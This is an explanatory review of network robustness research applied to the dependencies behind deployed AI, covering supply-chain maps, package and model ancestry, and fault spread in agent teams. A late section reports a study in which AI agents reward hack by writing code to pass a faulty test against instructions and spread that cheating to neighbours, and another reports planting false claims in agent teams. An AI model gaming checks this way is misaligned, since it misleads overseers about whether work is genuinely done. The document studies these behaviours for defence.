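With k = 2.5 and ζ = 50, the formula gives a critical radius of about 60 lattice units. In a simulation of 4,000 by 4,000 sites, a hole of radius 69, covering only about 0.09% of the map, destroyed the whole system. For many rounds, failures occurred at random in a ring around the hole. The front then moved outwards by about 0.6ζ, or 30 lattice units, per round. This example is extreme because an average degree of 2.5 is barely above the minimum of 2.4554 that a pair of random networks needs.

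Vaknin and colleagues found that the critical radius is independent of the system's size only when the side of the map is longer than about 18ζ, or 900 lattice units in the same example. In a smaller system, the links reach across most of the map, so the two layers behave like ordinary random networks and the attacker has to remove a fixed fraction of all the nodes.

### Systems without dependency links

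A system can be metastable even without separate dependency links. In *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied single networks in which a node fails when it has fewer than k working neighbours. (This k is a minimum, not the average degree.) The nodes that remain when the failures stop form the network's k-core.

In the simplest example, every node in a square lattice needs all four of its neighbours. This lattice is unstable because removing any node leaves its four neighbours with only three each, so they fail, then their neighbours fail, until nothing is left. Most of the simulations by Xue and colleagues were less extreme. They used a million nodes with an average of ten links each, and each node needed at least five working neighbours. Link lengths again followed an exponential distribution with characteristic length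 ζ.

Under random removal, these networks are most fragile at ζ = 6, where they fail after losing about 28% of their nodes. They decline gradually when ζ is smaller and collapse abruptly when it is larger. Xue and colleagues varied both ζ and the average degree in localized attacks, and found the same three phases as in the coupled lattices. In the metastable phase, the nodes just outside a large enough hole have lost so many neighbours that they fail too, and the damage spreads outwards. Once the network is large compared with ζ, the critical radius no longer depends on the network's size.

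The k-core results suggest that metastability can occur even when nodes have several alternative partners rather than one irreplaceable one, provided that each node needs a minimum number of partners and that these are close enough together to be lost at the same time. Xue and colleagues conjecture that coupled networks and k-core systems belong to a wider class of systems that behave similarly near collapse, but they say it is still unknown whether this class exists.

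So far, the evidence for the metastable phase comes from simulations and theory. According to Gross and colleagues, the superconducting experiments mentioned earlier covered only separate layers and layers coupled over long distances. They expect a metastable phase to appear when heat travels an intermediate distance, so that warming a small spot could change the state of the whole sample. In 2026, Xue and colleagues still listed experiments with a controlled range of heat as future work.

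## When is a localized attack no worse than random removal?

Whether a small hole can destroy a large system depends on how the system is built. According to Berezin and colleagues, a hole of fixed size would not spread through their lattices if the dependency links were removed, shortened to zero, or allowed to reach any distance. In networks without geography, where distance is only a count of links, a localized attack can do more damage than random removal, the same amount, or much less, depending mainly on how unequal the nodes' degrees are.

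### Lattices in which a hole stays put

In a single square lattice without dependency links, a node outside the hole fails only if it loses its path to the giant component, and a hole cuts few paths. A hole with a radius of 100 lattice units removes about 31,400 nodes but breaks only about 800 links to surviving nodes. Removing as many nodes at random from a million-node lattice would break about 120,000 such links. Shao and colleagues point out that an attacker working outwards from one point would have to remove practically every node of a very large lattice to destroy the giant component, compared with 41% at random. Random removal therefore overstates the danger of a localized attack in this lattice.

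Two coupled lattices behave the same way if every node depends on the node at the same position in the other lattice. A hole in one lattice then makes an identical hole in the other. The nodes at the rim keep their partners, so no weak ring forms around the hole.

This protection also requires short connectivity links. The two-layer networks of Vaknin and colleagues are equivalent to a system with dependency links of length zero, but they can still be metastable because their connectivity links are longer.

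Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues (2026), in *Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks*, found that long links can also make such a system collapse abruptly without a localized attack. They placed the nodes of two networks along a line and made each node depend on the node at the same position in the other network. The probability of a link between two nodes at distance d was proportional to 1/d^(1+σ), so a smaller σ meant more long links. As they made links scarcer, the mutual giant component collapsed abruptly when σ was 0.35 or less, but shrank gradually when σ was 0.4 or more. When they chose the dependency partners at random instead, the collapse was abrupt at every value of σ.

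When dependency links can have any length, the secondary failures are scattered. A hole of 300 nodes in a million-node lattice then disables about one node in 3,300 in B, far too few to break it up, and the share is even smaller in a larger lattice. However, links of unlimited length protect only against holes of fixed size, and a large enough random loss still makes the pair collapse abruptly. Xue and colleagues explain that when dependencies span the whole lattice, the cascade thins it almost evenly, so the system can collapse without a hole spreading across it.

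The safety of a single spatial network also depends on what a node needs to work. The argument above assumes that belonging to the giant component is enough, but in the k-core networks described earlier it is not. Xue and colleagues expect those networks to be vulnerable to collapse from a small hole whenever each node needs at least three working neighbours. With a minimum of one or two, failures do not spread far enough to cause an abrupt collapse.

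### Networks without geography

Shao and colleagues also studied networks with random links and no spatial layout. The shells around a starting node grow quickly in such a network, so a large hole borders many of the surviving nodes. The hole tends to reach well-connected nodes early, because more links lead to them, and losing them weakens the network. But a second effect limits the damage, because only the nodes at the hole's surface lose links, whereas random removal takes links from nodes everywhere.

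Their equations capture both effects with a single number, f, which starts at 1 and falls as the hole grows. A node with k links escapes the hole with probability f^k, so every extra link makes escape less likely. If P(k) is the share of nodes with k links, the fraction of nodes outside the hole is

p = Σ P(k) f^k.

Suppose the hole covers half of an Erdős-Rényi network with an average degree of 4. Then f is about 0.83, so a node with one link has an 83% chance of being outside the hole, and a node with ten links has a 15% chance. The survivors averaged only 3.3 links before the attack, because the hole contains many of the best-connected nodes. But they keep about 60% of those links, or 2 each on average. Removing half the nodes at random also leaves the survivors with an average of 2 links, because they start with an average of 4 and keep 50% of them.

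In this network, the two effects cancel exactly at every stage of the attack. The giant component is therefore the same size whether an attacker destroys a neighbourhood or picks nodes at random, and p_c is 0.25 in both cases.

In a random-regular network, every node has the same number of links, so there are no hubs for the hole to swallow and a localized attack is weaker than random removal. With four links per node, the fraction of nodes outside the hole is p = f⁴, and the survivors keep a share f² of their links, which equals √p. A node reached by following a link had three other links before the attack. The giant component disappears when an average of one of them remains:

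3√p = 1, so p_c = 1/9.

Under random removal, the surviving nodes keep only a share p of their links, so the condition becomes 3p = 1 and p_c = 1/3. Random removal must therefore take out 67% of the network to reach the threshold, compared with 89% for an attack that works outwards from one node. For k links per node, the threshold under localized attack is (k − 1)^(−k/(k−2)). With three links per node, the share that must be removed is 50% at random and 87.5% under localized attack.

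### How unequal must the degrees be?

A scale-free network can have hubs with hundreds of links, and even a small hole is likely to reach them. If the average degree is 3, f is still about 0.99 when the hole covers 3% of the nodes. A node with two links then has a 98% chance of being outside the hole, but a hub with 100 links has only a 37% chance. If 3% of the nodes were removed at random instead, the hub would have a 97% chance of surviving.

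For scale-free networks, Shao and colleagues found that localized attack does more damage than random removal only when the power-law exponent is below a critical value, meaning that the degrees are very unequal. Above that value, random removal does more damage because the limited surface of the hole matters more than the loss of hubs. The critical value varies with the smallest, largest and average degree, so the exponent alone does not determine which attack is worse.

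*How degree distribution broadness influences network robustness* (Yuan, Shao and colleagues, 2015) offers a simpler guide based on comparing the variance of the degrees with their average. In networks whose degrees follow a bell curve with an average of 4, localized attack did less damage than random removal when the variance was below about 4, and more when it was above. In an Erdős-Rényi network the variance equals the average, which fits the exact tie between the two attacks. A wider spread of degrees made the bell-curve networks more robust to random removal but less robust to localized attack, so a network that does well against random failures may do poorly against a localized attack.

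They also mixed two groups of nodes with different average degrees, and in these mixtures localized attack was always more damaging than random removal. For example, if 70% of the nodes average 4 links and the other 30% average 12, their equations give a critical loss of 88% for random removal but only 72% for localized attack. The variance rule is a rule of thumb drawn from these two families of networks, and it may be wrong near the boundary in others.

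Coupling two networks does not change this pattern. Yuan and colleagues found that two fully interdependent Erdős-Rényi networks have the same threshold, 2.4554/k, under localized attack and random removal. Localized attack is worse only when another factor is present, such as geography or unequal degrees.

Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, may also matter. *Localized attack on clustering networks* (Dong, Hao and colleagues, 2016) reports that localized attack does more damage than random removal in networks with many triangles. However, each triangle in the paper's model gives a node two links at once, which raises the variance of the degrees above their mean, so unequal degrees may explain part of the difference.

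### Random, localized and hub-targeted attacks compared

*k-core percolation on complex networks* (Yuan, Dai and colleagues, 2016) compared all three attacks under the k-core rule on networks without geography. Its hub-targeted attack again removed nodes with a probability proportional to degree, so it did not always remove hubs first.

One test used an Erdős-Rényi network with an average degree of 10, in which every node needed at least four working neighbours. Random and localized attacks both destroyed the network's k-core after removing 48.5% of the nodes. The calculated figure for a hub-targeted attack was about 42%. If nodes needed only to belong to the giant component, random and localized attacks would each have to remove 90%. The four-neighbour rule therefore makes this network much more fragile, but it doesn't make localized attack worse than random removal.

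In scale-free networks with an exponent of 2.3, however, localized attack did about as much damage as hub-targeted attack, and both did much more than random removal. Yuan and colleagues explain that a hub is only a few steps from any node in such a network, so the removed region reaches the hubs soon after it starts to grow. An intruder who moves from neighbour to neighbour can then do roughly as much harm as an attacker who knows each node's degree. An attacker who removes the largest hubs strictly in order may do more harm than either, since a stronger preference for hubs did still more damage in the Erdős-Rényi case.

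The rankings were the same for partly coupled pairs of networks. When half the nodes in two Erdős-Rényi networks depended on a partner, random and localized attacks had equal thresholds and the hub-targeted attack was more damaging. For scale-free pairs, localized and hub-targeted attacks were again about equally damaging.

The harm from losing hubs also varies with the spread of degrees. Artime and colleagues note that networks with fairly even degrees respond similarly to random failures and hub-targeted attacks, because their largest degree is not far from the average. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, removed the best-connected 10% of nodes from several networks with an average degree of 4, then deleted links at random to find what share of links the remaining nodes needed to stay connected. For an Erdős-Rényi network, the required share rose by 43%. For a network with large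 hubs, it more than quadrupled, from 17% to 78%.

### Why the starting node matters

Most studies of localized attacks pick the starting node at random and report an average over many runs. Chujyo and colleagues object that this average does not show how much the damage varies with the starting node. They attacked each network from up to 100 starting nodes, with 100 runs from each, and compared the robustness scores. The score cannot be much above 0.5, even for a network that never breaks apart.

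They compared these scores with their index of how fast an attack cuts links. To calculate the index, they removed nodes outwards from a starting node, added up the degrees of all the nodes removed so far after each step, and averaged these running totals over the attack. In a power grid with 494 nodes, the index correlated with robustness at −0.81, compared with −0.11 for the starting node's own degree. The starting node's degree was a poor guide to robustness in all seven real networks they tested, which included airline routes and a social network.

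Their index failed in one of the seven networks, a network of human diseases with 516 nodes. Two starting nodes had almost the same index, 1,344 and 1,336, but attacks from one left a robustness score of 0.34 and attacks from the other left 0.16, a difference hidden by their average of 0.25. The more dangerous starting node was near the core of the network, and the other was closer to the edge. This network consists of small clusters joined by a few bridges, so the damage depends on which links an attack cuts as well as how many.

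A tester who launches localized attacks from random starting nodes can therefore still underestimate what an informed intruder could do.

### Where random removal understates the danger

The table compares each attack with randomly removing the same number of nodes. The shape of an AI deployment's dependencies determines which row it resembles. The rows on localized attack describe attacks that start from an average or typical node, so an attacker who chooses the starting node well may do more harm.

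| Type of network | Type of attack | Does random removal understate the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Single lattice without dependency links | Localized | No, it overstates it |
| Coupled lattices with short connectivity links and partners at the same position | Localized | No, it overstates it |
| Coupled lattices with dependencies of limited length, in the metastable phase | Localized | Yes, and more so in larger systems |
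| Coupled lattices with dependencies of unlimited length | Localized, with a hole of fixed size | No |
| Two-layer spatial network with longer connectivity links, in the metastable phase | Localized | Yes, and more so in larger systems |
| Single spatial network whose nodes need at least three working neighbours, in the metastable phase | Localized | Yes, and more so in larger systems |
| Random-regular network | Localized | No, it overstates it |
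| Erdős-Rényi network, single or coupled | Localized | No, the two are equal |
| Erdős-Rényi network, single or coupled | Hub-targeted | Yes, moderately |
| Scale-free network with very unequal degrees | Localized | Yes |
| Scale-free network with very unequal degrees | Hub-targeted | Yes, greatly |

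## What shape do the dependencies behind deployed AI have?

Random losses may understate the danger of concentrated ones, depending on how a system's parts are connected. Researchers have begun to map these connections for AI services. Some maps show companies, while others show software packages or AI models, so a link may represent anything from a business deal to a line of code. Only some of these are dependency links, which pass on failure immediately.

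### Companies

To build the map in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started with 36 organizations that provide large AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI. For each one, their software searched Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments in every month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read the pages and recorded which organizations supplied, funded or worked with which others. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct on every point, one had the wrong status, and they could not verify the other four.

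A small share of companies has most of the links. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality from 0, where all companies have equal shares, to 1, where one company has everything. It is 0.835 for established relationships between companies, and the top tenth, about 370 companies, hold 80% of the total relationship strength. Cen and colleagues measure strength by counting a company's relationships again each month, so a partnership that appears in the news in ten months counts ten times.

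Computing hardware is the most concentrated part of the map, as the table shows. The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. One divided by this index is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same index.

| Part of the map | Companies | Gini coefficient | Share of the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
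|---|---|---|---|---|
| All established relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38 |

Some of this concentration comes from the method. A search that begins with 36 organizations will find more links for those 36 than for anyone else, and more for companies that journalists follow closely. However, Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show even higher concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have both grown since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which indicates less concentration.

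The companies with the most links are not necessarily the ones others depend on most. Google has the most links, followed by NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, and Microsoft. When Cen and colleagues ranked companies by how far upstream they are in supply relationships, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first, although it isn't among the 15 best-connected companies.

Counting every organization downstream of a company can also mislead. Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, has 78 supply links, compared with Google's 426. But 877 organizations are within two steps downstream of Together AI, compared with 1,019 for Google, because some of Together AI's customers have many customers of their own. Most of those 877 would probably carry on as before if Together AI failed.

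Cen and colleagues also used an algorithm to divide the map into communities of organizations with many links to one another. One contains OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and another contains DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. About 55.4% of all links join organizations in different communities, and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have the most neighbours outside their own community. The industry therefore has few natural barriers that would keep a problem at one of these companies within a single community.

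### Software packages

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 open-source packages for building software with language models, collected from two public registries. Each link on the map means that one package requires another, which is much closer to a dependency link than a business partnership is.

The map consists of 2,571 overlapping dependency trees. Each tree starts from a package that needs no other package on the map, and contains everything that depends on it, directly or through other packages. If every dependency is strict, the downstream loss of the starting package is the size of its tree minus one. The median tree has 2 packages, so the median downstream loss is one. But the average tree has 91 packages and the largest has 5,205, more than a third of the map. The 100 largest trees contain about 77% of the nodes.

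The number of direct dependents varies just as widely. About 99.3% of packages have fewer than five, but 1,891 packages depend directly on openai, a library for sending requests to OpenAI's models. About 2,485 depend on it directly or indirectly. The data-analysis library pandas has 1,864 direct dependents, and transformers, a library for running and training AI models, has 1,043.

Hu and colleagues also traced 180 known security flaws through the map. On average, a flaw could affect 142 packages two steps downstream, but the median was 5 and the maximum was 1,043. One flaw in the transformers package had 1,336 packages downstream in total. These counts measure how far a flaw could spread. The real damage may be much smaller, since a flaw affects a dependent package only if that package uses the faulty code.

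### AI models

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and small web applications. These applications directly used 2,975 models, of which 2,059 served a single application each. One of the most popular models served only 64.

The models' ancestry is far more concentrated. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Ma and colleagues traced these relationships among 109,211 models and found that 90.1% of them descended from 161 models.

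How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A fine-tuned model is a separate copy, so it keeps working if its parent disappears from the site, and an outage can cause almost no downstream loss. But if someone hid a fault in the parent before developers copied it, the copies might contain the fault too, and the downstream loss could be very large.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Some can run an attacker's code when a developer loads them. Only 22.1% of the flagged models were mentioned in public code on GitHub, and only 0.8% had fine-tuned versions. Even so, the flagged models appeared in 5,040 GitHub repositories and 1,239 web applications.

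A few of the flagged models accounted for much of the exposure. One of them, the sentiment classifier distilbert-student, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. Developers had also made 24 fine-tuned versions of it, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The flagged models had 419 fine-tuned versions in total, and about half came from four parent models.

But a mention in code doesn't prove that a live product uses the model. The most frequently mentioned flagged model, for example, is a tiny one that Hugging Face created for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues also found no code that checked where a flagged model came from or removed its dangerous parts, so developers who loaded one had little protection.

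Finished products seem to rely on even fewer models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly all rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A flaw shared by all versions in a family could affect many agents at once. Still, a family is not a single point of failure, because it contains several versions and customers may reach them through different clouds.

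### Why a connected map can hide failed software

For software, counting every node in the giant component as working can be badly wrong. If the hospital's cloud region fails, the chatbot is still linked to the model, the library and the filter. These four parts form one connected cluster, so they would all count as working, even though only the model works.

Mathlib, a library of mathematics that a computer can check, is a much larger example. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps its 7,563 modules, which are files that import definitions and results from one another. Removing the five most imported modules leaves 7,530 connected. But a module cannot work without the modules it imports. If the most imported module failed, its 167 direct importers would fail too, and so would every module that imports any of those. According to Li and colleagues, a change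 to the narrow base of the library affects a large fraction of everything above it.

Random loss also looks harmless if the only test is whether modules stay connected. When Li and colleagues removed 20% of the modules at random, practically all the remaining modules, 80% of the original number, stayed connected. With strict dependencies, most of these would fail. A module that needs ten others, directly or indirectly, works only if all eleven survive, and the chance of that is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

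Unlike the coupled lattices, software with strict dependencies and no spare parts usually can't survive large random losses. But it can often survive the failure of one component chosen at random, because most components have few others depending on them.

Measures of connection can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues warn that packages that bridge otherwise separate trees could amplify cascading failures. One of their main examples, language-model-toolkit, connects the trees of openai, pandas and two other packages, but it has only two links. At least one must lead to a package it needs, so at most one other package depends on it directly. If it broke, openai and pandas would be unaffected.

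Downstream loss is a better measure because it follows dependencies in only one direction. It includes the failed component, every component that cannot work without it, every component that cannot work without those, and so on until nothing new fails. For a group, the calculation starts with all its members failing at once, because a component with two interchangeable suppliers fails only if it loses both.

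The result can still be too high if a fault affects only part of a component. In Mathlib, the median import uses 1.6% of the imported file's contents. Deleting the file would break every module that imports it, but an error in one of its definitions might affect very few of them.

### How well do the network models fit?

The cascades between coupled networks need damage to travel in both directions, but most software dependencies run one way. Hu and colleagues report 619 circular dependencies between packages, but this number is hard to interpret because they also treat each dependency tree as free of cycles.

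Some dependencies among companies form loops. NVIDIA has invested in the AI developer xAI, for example, and xAI trains its models on NVIDIA's chips. But this loop consists of money and equipment, so an outage at one company would not immediately stop the other. The same is true of many links further upstream. If TSMC stopped making chips tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running.

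A loop could have immediate effects, though, if a cloud provider relied on a language model to diagnose and repair its own systems and that model ran in the same cloud. A fault in the cloud could disable the tool for fixing it, much as the Italian power stations lost the communication network that controlled them.

The failure of a hub is a closer analogy for the dependencies behind deployed AI than a cascade between coupled networks. If a package fails at random, there is a 99.3% chance that it has fewer than five direct dependents, but the failure of the openai package could affect well over a thousand. This contrast can arise because many components depend on the same one, even if damage doesn't travel back and forth between networks.

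But the formulas for hub-targeted attacks don't carry over. They give the point at which a giant component disappears, and many of them assume that the number of links per node follows a power law. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on citations of definitions and theorems within Mathlib, and found that a power law with a cut-off at the top fitted better than a pure one. An engineer can expect a few components to matter far more than the rest, but can't use a percolation threshold to predict how many failures a real AI service would survive.

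Localized attacks may also work differently in AI systems than in scale-free networks, where they soon reach the hubs. Hubs are also close to other packages on Hu and colleagues' map, where about 93% of the dependency trees are at most three links deep. But small packages depend on the hubs, so damage passes from a hub to the small packages rather than from them to the hub.

An intruder who takes over a minor package can harm whatever depends on it, but doesn't gain control of the packages it needs. To move from a small application to the openai library, the intruder would need a second way in, such as a stolen password that works for both. To work out which parts an intruder could reach, an auditor would therefore need to know who has access to what, as well as having a map of dependencies.

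### Where could short-range dependencies arise?

In the metastable lattices, nodes depend only on nearby nodes. Geographical distance matters little for most AI software, since a program can use a package that someone wrote on the other side of the world. But components can also be close in the sense that they share something that can fail.

A cloud region is the most literal case of a shared dependency. An outage there stops every service that runs only in that region, not just the hospital's chatbot. The map of companies can't capture this because it shows a cloud provider such as Amazon as one node, however many regions it has.

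Gateways could have the same effect. Hu and colleagues classify 3,165 packages, nearly a quarter of their map, as gateways between applications and language models. Developers have many to choose from, but one organization may still send all its requests through a single gateway.

Customers can also depend on a single version of a model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, reports that newer models can break an agent's workflow, so some teams keep an old model running alongside the new one. If the provider withdrew the old version without warning, those teams could all have trouble on the same day, even if the provider's other models were working normally.

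Any of these failures could be large without spreading further. If services depend only on their own region, the damage stops at the region's border, just as a hole doesn't grow in coupled lattices with short links and partners at the same position. The damage could spread if services in a second region needed the failed ones, or if enough customers moved there to overload it.

Backup copies don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a service needs two of its three copies to handle its traffic, and all three run in neighbouring data centres. Such a service resembles the k-core networks, some of which are metastable. It would survive most single failures but could stop if one incident disabled two of the data centres.

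These are possibilities, and the maps provide no evidence that any AI system is metastable. To test for metastability, researchers would need to know which region, gateway and model version each deployment uses, and how its load moves after a failure. They could then look for a critical size that stays the same as the system grows.

### What happens when a deployment can switch supplier?

A deployment that can switch to another supplier in time has no dependency link to either one. Suppose 1,000 deployments use the same hosted model and 600 of them can switch immediately. An outage would then take down 400 deployments, although a map of the model's customers would show 1,000.

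*Measuring Agents in Production* found that 41% of the deployed agents in its survey use one model and 59% use several, but an agent that uses several may not be able to switch if one fails. Some teams send simple tasks to a small model and difficult ones to a large model to save money. The large model could perhaps take over if the small one failed, but the reverse is less likely. Other teams combine a speech model with a text model, and their agents need both, so the second model adds a dependency.

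Even a real spare may fail along with the original. Two models from different companies might run in the same cloud region, or the hospital might reach both through the same gateway. A spare can also be too small for the sudden demand. If all 600 deployments switched to one alternative provider, they might overload it, and its original customers would lose service too.

Switching to a spare also works better against outages than against tampering. An operator will usually notice that a model has stopped replying, and software can redirect requests automatically. A compromised gateway may keep running, so nobody sees a reason to switch. Even with a working spare, a compromised component can therefore cause large losses downstream when an outage of the same component would cause only small ones.

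Spare suppliers could protect AI services much as weaker coupling protects random networks from sudden collapse, but only if the spares don't share the weaknesses of the suppliers they replace. None of the maps records how many deployments have a tested spare.

### What the maps leave out

Private contracts are probably the largest gap. Cen and colleagues used only public documents, mostly in English, so a confidential agreement between a hospital and a model provider would not appear. Their documents include press releases, which can exaggerate a relationship, and about 80% of the relationships in a given month rest on a single document. Missing deals between small companies would make the industry look more concentrated than it is, while missing contracts with the largest suppliers would have the opposite effect.

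The maps of software omit whatever developers don't publish. Hu and colleagues covered open-source packages, which excludes companies' internal code and the systems behind hosted models. Ma and colleagues found that only 2,008 of the 3,859 Hugging Face applications listed the models they used, and only 308 directly named their datasets. A poisoned dataset could therefore have many downstream users whom nobody can identify from public records.

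Products that people use every day are almost as hard to trace. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries in their index of 30 agents. They asked the companies behind the agents to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. To learn what a particular deployment depends on, an auditor will need the contracts, access records and cloud settings of the operator and its main suppliers.

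## What happens when a central part of an AI system fails instead of a random one?

A map of dependencies shows which parts many others rely on, but not how much harm follows when one of them fails. Researchers have measured this in groups of AI agents by planting a fault in a chosen place and watching how far it spreads. For larger systems, the best evidence comes from real incidents, where nobody controlled the conditions.

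### One error in a team of four agents

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide up a task and read one another's messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built small teams of agents with six popular software frameworks. In each team, they put a false statement in one agent's standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents repeated or relied on the statement, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

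Two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, arrange the agents as a star. Each of these teams had a coordinator at the hub and three workers, such as a coder and a reviewer, who communicate mainly through the coordinator. An error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The coordinator's effect was therefore 10.31 times a worker's in LangGraph and 6.29 times in CrewAI.

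One agent in four is 25%, so rates this low mean that even the worker with the false statement often didn't use it. This may be partly because a LangGraph worker acts only when the coordinator calls it.

If a tester repeatedly planted the error in a randomly chosen member of the LangGraph team, one trial in four would hit the coordinator, and the average infection rate would be about 32%. If the team had 99 workers and the infection rates for each role stayed the same, the average would be under 11%, and only one trial in a hundred would show the effect of an error in the coordinator. Xie and colleagues did not test teams of that size, so the rates might differ.

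To explain the spread, they use a model much like those for epidemics. In each round, an agent with the error passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent that has the error drops it with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. A hub with four workers has ρ = 2, and five agents who all read one another have ρ = 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless code word in teams of five. In the star, β was 0.67 and δ was practically zero, so the condition held easily. Agents almost never dropped the code word once they had picked it up.

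However, this condition is a poor guide to which teams are in danger. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the work of earlier ones, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet an error at the start of the chain reached 89% of the agents in LangChain and all of them in MetaGPT, because each agent had to pass it on only once and few dropped it. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

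The model also assumes that a worker influences the coordinator as easily as the coordinator influences a worker. If that were true, with β at 0.67 and δ near zero, an error planted in a worker would reach everyone within a few rounds. The measured gap suggests that workers follow a coordinator's instructions much more readily than a coordinator adopts a worker's claim.

Teams with the same structure can still behave differently. In a separate test, a credible-looking false claim sent as an ordinary message corrupted the final output in at least 98% of LangGraph's runs in every setting, but in only 32% to 52% of CrewAI's. Both teams were arranged as a star, so a map of who reads whom would not show this difference.

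Xie and colleagues also tried a filter that splits each message into single claims and blocks any that contradict confirmed facts. The filter alone kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% of runs. Looking up doubtful claims only when they came from hubs (agents that combine, summarise or decide) raised this to 93%. Looking up every doubtful claim raised it only to 94%, and the agents processed nearly twice as much text for each successful run.

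### Removing agents from a large network

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula et al., 2026) applies the classic removal test to a much larger group of agents. They come from Moltbook, a social platform launched in January 2026 where AI agents write the posts and comments. Sodano and colleagues collected 1.54 million comments and drew a link from each commenter to the post's author. The resulting network has nearly 40,000 agents, 99.9% of them in a single connected cluster.

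An agent's in-degree is the number of agents that have commented on its posts, and its out-degree is the number of agents whose posts it has commented on. The table gives the size of the largest cluster after each kind of removal, as a share of its original size.

| Agents removed | At random | Highest in-degree first | Highest out-degree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
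| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing agents at random shrinks the cluster by little more than the number removed. Targeted removal does far more damage, but only if the attacker picks the right kind of hub. Removing the 400 or so agents that comment most widely breaks off a quarter of the network, while removing the 400 with the most commenters is hardly worse than removing 400 at random. An auditor who began with the most popular agents would therefore not have started with the ones whose removal does the most damage.

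This may be because activity is so uneven. The median agent wrote one comment, while the busiest wrote 120,969, about 8% of the total. Many agents are probably connected to the network mainly because a busy commenter replied to them, so removing that commenter disconnects them.

An agent that loses its commenters can still post, though, so a comment is not a dependency. Sodano and colleagues also ignored the direction of the links when they measured the cluster. Their figures describe how quickly the conversation would fragment, but not how many agents would stop working.

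### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

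Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the code its six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One agent was planted to cheat in every round, and 64 were planted to always submit honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

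Since every agent had the same number of neighbours, these networks had no hubs. The experiment therefore can't show whether a central cheater does more harm than any other.

Not all the cheating started with the planted agent, either. The first 11% amounts to about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters had not seen its code. Vaid found in another experiment that seeing honest teammates fail the test can prompt some agents to cheat. Cheating also depended on the problem the agents were given. On a second problem, no other agent cheated in any round, although the planted one was still cheating.

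For an auditor, the difference between how agents behave alone and how they behave in teams may matter more than the network results. When Vaid tested agents of the same model alone, 7% cheated. In small teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. A tester who examined randomly chosen agents one at a time would find that about 7% cheat, however large the sample. To see the higher rate, the tester would have to let agents read one another's graded work. Results from one model also may not hold for another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

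### The failure of Amazon's us-east-1 region

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB became unreachable in us-east-1, the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a program that updates the database's entry in the domain name system, the Internet's address book. AWS ran three independent copies of this program so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy was unusually slow and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. This left the entry empty, and none of the copies could repair it.

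Many other AWS services depended on DynamoDB and failed with it. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not start new ones, although servers that were already running stayed healthy. For about an hour and a half, customers of the Redshift data warehouse in every region could not use one type of login to run queries, because Redshift checked it through a service in us-east-1. The messaging app Signal was also disrupted for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

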